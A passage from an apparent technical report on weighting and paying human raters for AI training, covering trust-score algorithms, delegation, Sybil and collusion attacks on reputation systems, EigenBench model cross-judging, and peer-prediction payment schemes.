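| Anyone, with equal probability | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Ada | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

EigenKarma, a prototype voting system for online communities, applies this idea to upvotes. When a user upvotes someone's post, the system treats the upvote as a small sign of trust in that person, and a little of that trust spreads to the people that person has upvoted. The system computes scores separately for each user from their own network, so two users can see different numbers on the same profile. Upvotes from people outside a user's network don't affect the scores that user sees.

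Personal scores suit readers who are choosing what to read, but these readers may see only what their own circle already approves of. A developer training a reward model must instead turn the raters' judgments into one set of labels, so someone must decide whose point of view counts. Choosing the seeds is one way to decide. If the developer chooses staff members as seeds, raters score well when people close to the staff approve of them. That fits Coyne's role of extension, in which raters stand in for the designers, much better than a role in which raters have their own authority.

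### Compared with delegation

The three raters' endorsements would be useless as delegations because Ben would have to choose between Ada and Cleo, and either choice would create a cycle that traps all three votes. Cycles do no harm in a trust calculation with restarts, and everyone's judgment still counts.

The restarts determine whether everyone keeps some influence. If they can lead to anyone, every rater has a score of at least a/n. With 100 raters and a at 15%, that minimum is 0.15% of the total, compared with an average of 1%. If restarts lead only to seeds, a newcomer whom nobody has endorsed has a score of zero. Newcomers to EigenTrust start at zero, so Kamvar and colleagues had the system choose a computer with no reputation 10% of the time, to give it a chance to earn one.

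Trust scores spread influence more widely than delegation does, but not always widely enough. In the star network that Kahng and colleagues used to argue against delegation, the central voter is right 80% of the time and everyone else is right two-thirds of the time. Suppose 100 people surround the central voter and all endorse them, and the central voter endorses each of the 100 equally. With uniform restarts and a at 15%, the central voter has 46% of the total weight. Their answer wins whenever at least 8 of the other 100 agree with it, which is almost always. The group is therefore right about 80% of the time, the same as under full delegation, while an equal vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

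Scores can also reinforce themselves if they determine who gets the work. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest computers in which each download came from the highest-scored computer that had the file. One computer kept gaining reputation until it was on course to handle almost every request it could answer, and a different computer dominated in each run. When they made the chance of being chosen proportional to the score, the computer that had dominated handled only 8% of requests. A developer who always sends difficult items to the top-scored rater could make one rater dominant by chance in the same way.

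In *Open Rating Systems*, Guha considered using PageRank to rate the raters on review websites and raised two objections. The first is that each new endorsement a rater makes dilutes their earlier ones, although trusting one more person doesn't normally mean trusting the others less. In the three-rater example with uniform restarts, suppose Ben at first endorses only Ada. When he also endorses Cleo, Ada's score falls from 0.49 to 0.40, although his opinion of her hasn't changed. Ben's own score falls from 0.46 to 0.39, because less of the trust he passes on comes back to him. Raters who understood this would have a reason to endorse fewer people.

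Guha's second objection is that trust should fade with distance, but dividing up endorsements doesn't make it fade along a chain in which each person trusts just one other. Restarts make it fade somewhat. With *a* at 15%, about 44% of the trust that enters a chain is left after five steps, much as votes shrink in viscous democracy. But *a* also determines how much the seeds matter, so the two effects can't be set separately.

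### What the scores measure

A trust score measures a rater's standing among the other raters. These formulas don't use ground truth, so the score is useful only if standing correlates with good judgment.

*Eigenmorality* (Aaronson, 2014), a blog post by a computer scientist, shows that a score of this kind can be badly wrong about who is moral. Aaronson proposed defining a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones, and using the eigenvector method to resolve the circularity. His student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on programs playing a repeated game in which each could cooperate with or betray its partner, and the results mostly matched intuition. Aaronson then imagined a society in which 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2%, whom they pick out by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are kind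 to one another and cruel in return. Under the calculation, the majority score as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

Suppose a society of 100 people is split into a majority of 98 and a minority of 2, and each group is kind to its own members and cruel to the other group. Kindness counts as 1 and cruelty as 0, everyone starts with one credit, and people count as kind to themselves. After one round, each member of the majority has 98 credits and each member of the minority has 2. After two rounds they have 9,604 and 4, and the minority's share continues to shrink towards zero. If cruelty counts as −1 instead, the first round gives each member of the majority 96 credits and each member of the minority −96. Because the two groups behave identically, which one scores higher depends entirely on which is larger.

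EigenTrust is less extreme because it makes each person's endorsements sum to 1. If neither group endorses anyone in the other and restarts can lead to anyone, all 100 people have the same score, so the minority has 2% of the weight, as it would in an equal vote. But if all the seeds belong to the majority, the minority has no weight.

After readers objected, Aaronson added several replies, including one about the order of events. The original calculation can't distinguish a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes from an ethnic minority that people hate for being different. He suggested that a moral person should be the first to betray someone only when there is good reason to think that person immoral. Applying this rule would require data on who started each conflict and what they knew. A comparable rule for raters might count a low opinion of a colleague only if it came with examples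 of that colleague's mistakes.

Another of Aaronson's replies concerns "eigendemocracy", his separate proposal to use trust scores in political decisions. He claimed that it might do better on average than majority voting when the public broadly agrees on who the experts are but doesn't follow their advice. He denied that the most trusted people are right by definition. If the public trusts people with evil beliefs, the results will be evil, but ordinary democracy has the same weakness. He also argued that a minority would gain influence if highly trusted members of the majority respected it.

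The size of that gain depends on who endorses whom. Suppose 10 of 100 raters are experts, with uniform restarts and a at 15%. If every rater gives half of their endorsement to the experts as a group, the experts hold 44% of the weight. If the other 90 instead endorse only one another, while the experts give half of their endorsements to capable people outside their group, the experts' share falls to 2.6%, and each expert has about a quarter of an ordinary rater's weight. The experts would have kept 10% if they had endorsed only one another, so they lose weight by endorsing outsiders who don't endorse them back.

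Aaronson considered honesty the biggest problem for eigendemocracy. PageRank works partly because people have reasons to link to a web page other than raising its rank. If people state whom they trust only to influence decisions, they can choose the outcome they want and then endorse whoever supports it. He concluded that the trust network needs some other purpose, but admitted that he had no good answer for what that should be. A developer might already have such a network, such as records of which colleagues raters consult when they are unsure. Those records would become less informative once raters knew that consultations affected their influence, and fake accounts and collusion would remain a threat.

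Many systems also assume that people who do good work are good judges of others. Kamvar and colleagues assume that computers that supply genuine files will also report honestly on other computers. In EigenKarma, an upvote for someone's post increases the influence of that person's own votes, even if the upvoter thinks the person has terrible taste. Endorsements of a person's judgment are therefore the safest kind to use when choosing raters.

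### Language models that judge one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applied EigenTrust to language models to measure how well they live up to a written set of values, called a constitution. The constitutions include ones for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology. Reasonable judges can disagree about whether an answer is kind, so there was no ground truth to score against.

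Each model in the test is both a candidate and a judge. Two models answer the same question, usually from an online forum, and are not told what the test is about. A third model receives the constitution and the two answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them. It comments on each answer separately, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and if its preference reverses with the order, the result counts as a tie.

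A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties then estimates how strongly each judge favours each candidate. From these estimates, Chang and colleagues calculate the probability that each judge would choose each candidate's answer as the best. EigenTrust treats these probabilities as endorsements and turns them into scores, so a model that other models consider kind has more influence over which models are scored as kind.

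In the main test, eight models produced about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for kindness and Llama 4 Maverick ranked last. The ranking differed noticeably from how the models rated themselves. Grok 4 gave itself the highest possible score for kindness but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score of the eight and ranked third.

Chang and colleagues checked the method on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered 448 multiple-choice questions and judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. It placed the bottom four models exactly right but was less reliable near the top, where the most accurate model came third and the third most accurate came eighth.

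Chang and colleagues compare this result with a random ranking, which would almost never come so close. Weighting the same judges equally would be a more demanding baseline. The highest-scored model had only 1.6 times the weight of the lowest-scored one, so equal weights might have produced a similar ranking. The result is good evidence that models can recognise better answers more often than chance, but it does little to show that EigenTrust improves on a plain average.

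The comparison with people has a similar limitation. Seven people, some of whom wrote the paper, judged answers for kindness, each on about 50 questions. Chang and colleagues calculated a set of scores for the eight candidates from each person's and each model's judgments, then measured how far apart these sets were. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model, so they concluded that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate one another's.

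The first average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, the average distance between two people is about 0.37, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. This may only mean that the people's tastes varied widely, or that 50 questions were too few to measure them precisely. The test also compares individual judges with one another, so it does not show whether the combined EigenTrust score matches human opinion.

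A third check used a model that other researchers had trained to be more loving. The original version, Llama 3.1 8B, came last of six models on a constitution about love. The trained version came second, just behind a version that had only been given the constitution as an instruction. EigenBench can therefore detect a large, deliberate change in character. Scores were fairly stable when Chang and colleagues reworded the constitution for conservatism or added models, but some changed considerably when the questions changed. Grok 4's kindness rating rose from 1468 to 1559 when the questions came from conversations with AI assistants, a 91-point rise in a test where first and last place were 116 points apart.

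Chang and colleagues acknowledge that whether their central premise holds depends on the value being judged. Kind models may be better at recognising kindness, but there is little reason to think that plain-spoken models are better at recognising plain speech. Models can also share a mistaken idea of kindness, in which case a model with a better idea would lose influence. One remedy is to let people supply the restarts, which the researchers tried in a further experiment by basing a chosen fraction of the trust on two people's judgments of the models instead of the models' judgments of one another. A developer could use this to limit how far the models' consensus moves from human opinion, but the scores would then depend on which people the developer chose.

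### Ranking values instead of people

PageRank can also rank the values that should guide a model without scoring the participants, so no one gains influence by being admired. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes such a method, called moral graph elicitation. Each point in the graph is a value, and an arrow from one value to another means that participants consider the second wiser in a particular situation.

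For the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues selected 500 people in the United States to match the country's population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

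A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how the AI should respond. If someone began with a political slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when making such choices in their own life. The answers became a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. One participant's card might have the AI look for ways to help the girl make her own choice, while another's might have it help her find people with more life experience.

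Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, each about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, an arrow between the two values was added to the graph. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank so that participants' judgments could build on one another. If one participant considers value A wiser than value B, and another considers value C wiser than A, some of B's support passes through A to C. Counting each value's votes separately would lose this connection. They compare the method to filling a job by asking everyone who the best person they know is and following the referrals, instead of having everyone vote for a candidate.

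Their main evidence that this helps comes from the abortion question. They identified 60 interviews with participants who had either had an abortion or considered one, and treated this experience as a form of expertise. The most common value in these interviews, which they called "informed autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As the graph grew, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This gives some support to the idea that PageRank can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. But the result rests on one value from about 13 interviews, and it counts as a success only if experience of the decision leads to wiser values.

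The evidence that participants accepted the process is stronger. About 89% felt well represented, and 89%, including people whose value hadn't won, thought the graph placed their own value fairly. These figures matter if the aim is to represent a community's views, but they don't measure accuracy, and people may approve of a process without being able to tell how much the software influenced it. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. With only slightly more than one arrow per value, a few swayed judgments could change the ranking. The trial also covered only one country and didn't include training a model on the graph.

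Participants' judgments produced one small cycle, in which each value was rated wiser than the one before. PageRank could have handled it, but Klingefjord and colleagues left those arrows out. They expect cycles to appear where people disagree about who should have power and no wiser value can satisfy both sides. For such questions, they suggest training separate models for different groups or deciding by another method, such as a vote.

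## Capture through fake accounts, collusion and bribery

Trust scores are only as reliable as the endorsements they are based on, and raters can endorse dishonestly to gain influence. In the simplest scheme, two people endorse each other and nobody else.

### Two raters who endorse only each other

Suppose Dan and Eve do this in a group of 100. The other 98 endorse one another evenly, except that one of them gives a tenth of their endorsement to Dan. That rater starts with 1% of the trust, so 0.1% of the total passes to Dan in the first round. As with any closed group, none of it comes back. In each later round, the other 98 lose about 1/980 of their remaining trust. Their share falls from 98% at the start to about 35% after 1,000 rounds and 0.6% after 5,000, and it continues toward zero.

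Damping limits the gain. Let a again be the fraction of everyone's trust that goes into the common pool in each round, let x be the trust that outsiders direct to a closed group in each round, and let p be the group's share of the pool. The group's total, R, settles where R = (1 − a)(R + x) + ap, which gives

R = p + x(1 − a)/a.

When a is 15%, each unit of x adds about 5.7 units to the group's total. Here x is about 0.1%, so the stray endorsement adds about 0.6 percentage points.

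| Method | Dan and Eve's share |
|---|---|
| Equal count | 2.0% |
| Trust scores without damping | 100% |
| Damping, restarts to anyone | 2.6% |
| Damping, restarts only to the other 98 | 0.6% |

Dan and Eve still gain by endorsing each other. If they endorsed outsiders instead, each unit of x would add only about 0.85 units to their total. The gain also depends on whom they fool. If someone who holds 10% of the trust gives them a tenth of his endorsement, their total rises by nearly 6 points. Raising a to 50% would cut the multiplier from 5.7 to 1, but honest endorsements would then count for less too.

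### Fake accounts

Dan can also collude without Eve by opening a second account. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person runs several accounts that pose as different people. If a rater of average standing in a large group opens one extra account and has the two endorse only each other, the original account's score roughly quadruples, with restarts to anyone and a at 15%. Each new account also gets its own share of the pool. A member of a group of 100 who adds 100 accounts controls 101 of the 200 accounts, and so at least 50.5% of the weight, even if nobody else endorses any of them.

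Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, worked out which scoring formulas can resist attacks that use fake accounts. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), present their two standards. A formula is value-sybilproof if fake accounts can't raise an attacker's score, and rank-sybilproof if they can't help an attacker overtake anyone. The attacker may divide incoming endorsements among the accounts but can't create more endorsements from real people.

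Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric formula is rank-sybilproof, even if the attacker can add only one account. The only exceptions are useless formulas, such as one that gives everyone the same score. A symmetric formula depends only on the pattern of endorsements, so swapping two raters' names swaps their scores. An attacker with unlimited accounts can therefore copy the entire network, with a fake account for every real rater and the same endorsements among the fakes. The formula can't distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake version of the top rater scores as highly as the real one.

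A trusted seed breaks this symmetry because the attacker can't copy it. The maximum-flow method treats each endorsement as a pipe of limited capacity and sets a rater's score to the largest amount of trust that could flow to them from the seed. Trust can reach the fake accounts only through endorsements from real people, so the method is value-sybilproof, meaning no fake can score higher than the attacker could have scored alone.

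But maximum flow isn't rank-sybilproof. Suppose Ada is the seed, and her endorsements can carry 3 units to Dan and 2 to Finn. Dan's endorsement can carry another 2 units to Finn, so Finn scores 4 and Dan scores 3. If Dan moves his endorsement from Finn to a fake account, Finn's score falls to 2 and Dan overtakes him. Loiseau's slides are consistent with this example, but *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as meeting both standards.

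PathRank, which scores raters by their shortest path from the seed, meets both. Anyone whose shortest path runs through Dan is already further from the seed than Dan, so he cannot raise his own rank by cutting them off. But PathRank ignores every path except the shortest, so ten endorsements may count for no more than one.

Neither standard limits the attacker's total. Stannat and colleagues point out that under maximum flow, many fake accounts can each score nearly as much as their owner, because the method calculates each score separately. That may be harmless if the scores only determine whom to hire first. But if they serve as voting weights, an attacker with 50 accounts that score 3 each has a weight of 150. Under PageRank with restarts only to seeds, a closed group's total depends on x, however many accounts it contains, but one fake partner can still raise its owner's score, which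 maximum flow prevents.

### Advogato's flow limits

Advogato, a community site for free-software developers, limited the total number of fake accounts that could gain trust by computing a single flow through the whole network. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had already designed a flow method for deciding which cryptographic keys to trust, and showed that it resisted attack as well as any method could within their framework.

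On Advogato, members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. According to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*, all trust came from four seed members whose names were written into the program. Each seed had a capacity of 800, the people they certified had 200, and capacity kept falling with distance from the seeds. Each accepted member used up one unit of the trust that reached them and could pass on the rest.

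Suppose Dan tricks a member with a capacity of 12 into certifying him. The member uses one unit, so at most 11 of Dan's accounts can get in this way, however many he opens. This limit can also shut out honest newcomers, because anyone whose only route to the seeds runs through that member competes for the same 11 places.

The limit is weaker if the attacker can influence whom existing members certify. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* describes an attacker who wins over one member with a high capacity and many with a capacity of 1, then has the first certify all the others. This raises their capacity by moving them closer to the seeds. The gain grows with the square of the attacker's effort. With PageRank, the gain is at most a small constant times the score that the corrupted accounts had before the attack. A reader objected that the argument depends on a particular interpretation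 of the attack model. The dispute matters to a developer mainly because a method that is safe against fake accounts can still be vulnerable to the corruption of real ones.

### What one reliable rater can reveal

A developer can also look for hostile raters by examining their judgments instead of endorsements. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2011), showed how to identify spam from users' votes when a website's operator knows of only one user who is right more than half the time. The operator doesn't need to know that user's exact accuracy.

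The method compares items rather than people. If most informative raters give two items the same rating, the items are probably both good or both bad, and if most give them different ratings, one is probably good and the other bad. The method puts the comparisons for every pair of items in a table and uses the table's main eigenvector to sort the items into two groups. The table can't show which group is the good one, so the method chooses the labelling that agrees more often with the known rater.

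The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Each item is either good or bad, whatever the raters' tastes.
- Each honest rater has a fixed accuracy, ψ, that doesn't depend on the item.
- Raters' errors are independent.
- There are many raters and many items, and whether a rater judges an item doesn't depend on its quality.

A rater who is right with probability ψ has an informativeness of (2ψ − 1)². This is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 0.64 for someone who is right either 90% or 10% of the time, because the program can reverse the judgments of a rater who is usually wrong. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the share of wrongly labelled items shrinks towards zero as raters and items are added, provided average informativeness doesn't also shrink.

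The proof doesn't give a usable error rate for a particular group. But in simulations with 1,000 raters who each judged about 5% of 5,000 items, errors nearly disappeared once average informativeness reached 0.3, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%.

Hostile raters who are always wrong therefore help the program. Random voting does more damage, and coordinated voting is worse still. Ghosh and colleagues proved that b colluders add at most 6b/K to the bound on the share of wrong labels, however they vote, where K is the total informativeness of the honest raters. If 1,000 honest raters are each right 80% of the time, K is 360. Six colluders then add up to 10 percentage points to the bound, and 30 add up to 50 points, which makes the guarantee no better than a coin toss. The real damage may be much smaller, but the proof gives a useful guarantee only when colluders are a small proportion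 of raters.

The known rater can't protect the method against a large conspiracy, because that rater's judgments only determine which of the two groups is good. If enough colluders agree on a false way of dividing the items, the program will find their division, and it will be wrong to label either group as the good one.

Patient attackers may judge honestly for months to build a good record, then lie about the one item they care about. Under log-odds weights, a rater with a 95% record counts for about as much as 3.5 raters with 70% records. Ghosh and colleagues cap each rater's weight, so a few such attackers can't easily outvote a large honest group. The cap also somewhat reduces the influence of honest raters who really are that accurate.

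*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a stronger guarantee for a different problem, in which people repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. But the protocol lets each group reach its own conclusions, and a developer who needs one set of labels for everyone can't allow that.

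### Raters who choose among themselves

Raters who endorse colleagues often compete with them for the same weight, pay or position. A rater who expects to come second has a reason not to endorse the person likely to come first. According to Loiseau, if a formula is symmetric and an extra endorsement never lowers a person's rank, then in some network someone can raise their own rank by misreporting whom they trust. PageRank is one such formula.

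Impartial selection rules remove this temptation by making each person's chance of selection independent of whom they endorse. In 2011, Noga Alon and colleagues found that such a rule can choose very badly if it doesn't use chance. Suppose there are two raters, Ada and Ben, who endorse each other, and the rule picks Ada. If Ben withdraws his endorsement, his own chance of selection can't change, so the rule must still pick Ada, even though she now has no endorsements and Ben has one.

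Randomness can help stop raters from using their endorsements to get themselves chosen. A program can toss a coin for each rater to divide them into two groups, then choose the member of the first group with the most endorsements from the second. Only the second group's endorsements count, and no one in that group can be chosen.

However, the program ignores many endorsements and may exclude the best candidate. If the most popular rater has 20 endorsements, that rater has a 50% chance of being in the group of candidates, and in that case an average of 10 endorsers are in the other group. The winner therefore has at least 5 endorsements on average, a quarter of the maximum. Alon and colleagues showed that the loss becomes small when the program chooses a large panel instead of one person.

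These rules protect against individuals acting alone, but Dan and Eve could still agree to endorse each other, so that whichever becomes a candidate has the other's support.

### Redirecting and buying delegations

Delegation gives an attacker another target, because one person's choice can move other people's votes. In the earlier example of nine raters, Ada had three votes and Dan had two. If someone persuades Ben to delegate to Dan instead of Ada, Cleo's vote moves too, which Cleo may not find out, and Dan leads Ada by 4 to 1.

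In *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2024), Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues studied an outsider with a limited budget who can redirect delegations, each at a given price. In one example, six voters can approve several options, and anyone who delegates to several people approves everything that any of them approves. Redirecting one delegation makes the outsider's favourite the only option with five approvals, so it wins.

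A program can quickly work out whether the attacker's budget is large enough when each voter names at most one delegate and approves one option. The problem becomes NP-complete when voters can approve several options or name several delegates. This difficulty offers AI developers little protection, because a rater who picks the better of two answers and has a single delegate falls under the easy case, and even the hard cases are manageable in small groups. In the model, the attacker knows the whole delegation graph and how everyone will vote, so keeping both private is a better defence than relying on computational difficulty.

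An attacker may also want lasting influence rather than one result. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (2025) analyses an outsider who changes the conditions of a vote to give a favoured voter more power, whatever that voter then decides. This is closer to the risk a developer faces when raters keep the same delegates over thousands of items.

Capture has already happened in blockchain organisations. Token holders on the Steem blockchain elect "witnesses" to run the network, and Li and Pournaras recount how a hostile takeover in 2020 removed all the top witnesses. Cryptocurrency exchanges helped by voting with tokens that their customers had deposited, although those customers had never chosen a side. Many members then left for a new copy of the blockchain.

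On Arbitrum, another blockchain network, people can openly buy delegated votes for a single proposal. Li and Pournaras cite a 2025 news report about a user who gained control of $6.5 million in votes for $10,000, about 0.15% of their value. Renting votes can be this cheap because the owners keep their tokens and may not have planned to vote anyway. Raters paid the same whether or not their judgments are accurate would have just as little reason to refuse an offer for their delegations.

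People can be pressured with threats as well as bribes. Li and Pournaras note that members of the US Electoral College received death threats in 2016, and that two resigned instead of casting their votes.

One system of hidden delegations offers some protection against bribery. A voter under pressure can submit the delegation that a briber demands, hand over proof, and then submit a different one, since only the last submission counts. The briber can see that the voter submitted twice but can't tell whether the delegation changed. This protection fails if the briber insists on a single submission or waits to pay until the choices become public. Keeping the choices secret forever would prevent the second problem, but outsiders could no longer audit how the votes moved.

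### Which defences need verified identities

Many defences work only if each person has one account:

| Defence | Does it need one account per person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, or restarts to anyone | Yes | Every account adds weight |
| A cap on votes per delegate | Yes | A delegate can collect votes through several accounts |
| Impartial selection by random split | Yes | Fake accounts in one group can endorse their owner in the other |
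| Hidden delegations | Yes | Someone must first draw up a list of eligible voters |
| One known reliable rater | Partly | The method tolerates only a small proportion of fake accounts |
| Restarts to seeds, or Advogato's flow limits | No | New accounts gain nothing unless trusted members endorse them |

A company that pays its raters can check who they are before hiring them, though it still has to watch for people who share or sell their accounts. An open platform usually can't check everyone, but it can make accounts harder to open. Traupman mentions requiring new users to spend computing time or solve a CAPTCHA. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that such requirements discourage attacks without preventing them, which isn't enough if a few accounts can decide the result, as two can on a panel of three raters.

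Guha observes that closed rating systems, which check people in advance, struggle to keep up as the amount of material grows. The Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites, fell behind even though it didn't have to pay its editors, because central coordination became too complex.

Verified identities don't stop real people from colluding or taking bribes, but they do make random assignment effective. Suppose 10 of 1,000 raters collude and the developer sends each item to three raters at random. Colluders will hold a majority on only about 0.03% of panels. If each colluder could open 29 extra accounts, the figure would be about 14%. Delegation weakens this protection even when every identity is genuine, because the members of a randomly chosen panel choose who casts their votes.

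## Paying raters by comparing their reports (peer prediction)

Delegation and trust scores determine whose judgments count, but they don't give anyone a reason to judge carefully. A rater who earns a flat fee per item makes the most money by glancing at each answer. A developer that needs raters usually doesn't know the right answers, so it can't pay them for accuracy directly. Peer prediction instead pays each rater according to how their reports compare with other raters'. Developers can also use the same calculations to score raters or AI models without paying anyone.

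### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever they give the same answer. Suppose Ada and Ben judge which of two outputs, A or B, is better. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and A and B are equally likely to be better. Both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so honest reports agree 68% of the time. If both always say "A" without reading the outputs, they agree and get paid 100% of the time.

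In this case Ada gains nothing by always saying "A" on her own, because an honest Ben says "A" only half the time. But when one answer is much more common than the other, she can gain by always giving the common one, even if Ben is honest. Suppose they are checking outputs for errors and 90% of the outputs are fine. Ben then says "fine" 74% of the time. Ada agrees with him 68% of the time if she is honest and 74% of the time if she always says "fine". She therefore earns more by never reporting errors, which are what the developer most needs to hear about.

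### Turning a report into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy in the 2005 paper that gave peer prediction its name. The developer turns Ada's report into a forecast of Ben's report and pays her for the forecast's accuracy. In the example, the forecast gives Ben a 62% chance of saying "fine" if Ada reports an error, and a 78% chance if she says "fine".

The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most on average when their forecasts match what they really expect. One such rule pays 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the forecast probability of what Ben said. If Ada finds an error, she earns 0.763 on average by reporting it and 0.735 by saying "fine".

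To make these forecasts, the developer must already know how common each answer is and how accurate the raters are. The scheme is also "truthful" only in the sense that honesty is Ada's best choice if everyone else is honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) points out that there may be other equilibria in which everyone gives the same report whatever they saw, and that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium. In the example, two honest raters average 0.81 each, while two who always say "fine" earn 0.95 each.

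Kong and colleagues changed the payments so that honesty earns raters more than any other equilibrium, but according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the developer still needs the same detailed knowledge. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing it. The developer can ask raters how they expect others to answer, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or have each rater judge several items.

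### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, had each rater judge several items. In the simplest version of their method, Ada and Ben both judge item 1, Ada also judges item 2, and Ben also judges item 3. Ada gains 1 if their reports on item 1 match, and loses 1 if her report on item 2 matches Ben's on item 3. Items 2 and 3 are unrelated, so matches between those reports show how often Ada and Ben would agree through habit or luck.

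The table returns to the case in which A and B are better equally often:

| What Ada and Ben do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ada is honest, Ben always says "A" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they think | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
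| Both choose the longer output | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Constant answers now earn nothing, but the last row is a serious problem. If A is the longer output half the time, two raters who judge only by length earn nearly three times as much as two honest raters.

The developer can multiply all the payments by a fixed amount to cover the effort of judging. If Ada values the effort of judging an item carefully at 9 cents, the multiplier has to be more than 50 cents, because 0.18 × 50 cents is 9 cents. When 90% of items have the same answer, the average honest payment falls from 0.18 to about 0.065, and the multiplier has to be about $1.39.

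To use this method, the developer needs to know only that raters who try are right more than half the time and that neither answer is too rare. Raters can differ in accuracy, and the developer doesn't have to know by how much.

The guarantee is also stronger than in the 2005 method. Working carefully and reporting honestly on every item is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any rater more, provided raters can't tell the items apart before putting in effort. If all raters reverse their reports, they earn the same amount, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this too unnatural and risky to be likely.

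They also proved that a few trusted raters can help, even if the program doesn't know who they are. If there is any chance that Ada's report will be compared with a trusted rater's, everyone answering at random is no longer an equilibrium, as long as the multiplier is large enough, but it may have to be very large. Suppose everyone else tosses coins, and one comparison in 100 is with a trusted rater who is right 80% of the time. By working, Ada then earns an average of only 0.0018 times the multiplier, so the multiplier would have to exceed $50 to cover 9 cents of effort. The proof covers only reports unrelated to the item, so it doesn't rule out judging by length.

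### Scales with more than two answers

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) showed that paying for exact matches can fail on rating scales. If Ada thinks an essay is poor, Ben is more likely to call it poor, but he may also be more likely to call it fair. Suppose Ada says "poor" and Ben says "fair" on 10% of items, compared with 9% by chance, and the same is true with their roles swapped. If both say "poor" whenever they think an essay is poor or fair, these disagreements become matches. Each rater earns an extra 0.02 per item, and the developer can no longer tell poor essays from fair ones.

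Their solution, correlated agreement, treats two reports as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For answers i and j, the developer looks at

Δᵢⱼ = P(Ada says i and Ben says j) − P(Ada says i) × P(Ben says j).

A pair of answers counts as a match if Δᵢⱼ is positive. Raters again receive 1 for a match on the shared item and lose 1 for a match on unrelated items. "Poor" and "fair" already count as a match, so raters gain nothing by merging them. With two possible answers, the method is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's. In the table's example, Δ is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for each of the two matching pairs, and their sum, 0.18, is the average payment for honest reports.

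The developer only needs to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. It can estimate this from the reports, but the number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

"Truthful" has a slightly weaker meaning here, because some other strategies may pay as much as honesty. No combination of strategies pays more, and a rater who ignores the items earns strictly less. If raters are labelling photographs and "ape" and "monkey" are correlated with the same answers, Ada earns as much by calling every ape a monkey as by labelling it correctly. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that honesty is strictly best when no two answers have the same pattern of correlations. Shnayder and colleagues consider the weaker guarantee good enough in practice, because a rater who has already done the work has no reason to misreport the result.

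They also examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition for exact matching, and none of those with four or five grades did. Correlated agreement could distinguish all the grades on roughly half of the questions.

### A payment for comparisons

All these multi-item methods assume that items are interchangeable before anyone judges them. Comparisons between AI outputs don't fit this assumption, because if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C too. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment that uses this pattern, with data for training reward models in mind.

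The payment works as follows:

1. Ada compares outputs A and B.
2. The program finds a third output, C, that other raters have compared with both. Ben has compared C with B, and Cleo has compared C with A.
3. If Ada chose A, she gains 1 if Ben preferred C to B and loses 1 if he didn't.
4. She also loses 1 if Cleo preferred C to A and gains 1 if she didn't.
5. If Ada chose B, all these gains and losses are reversed.

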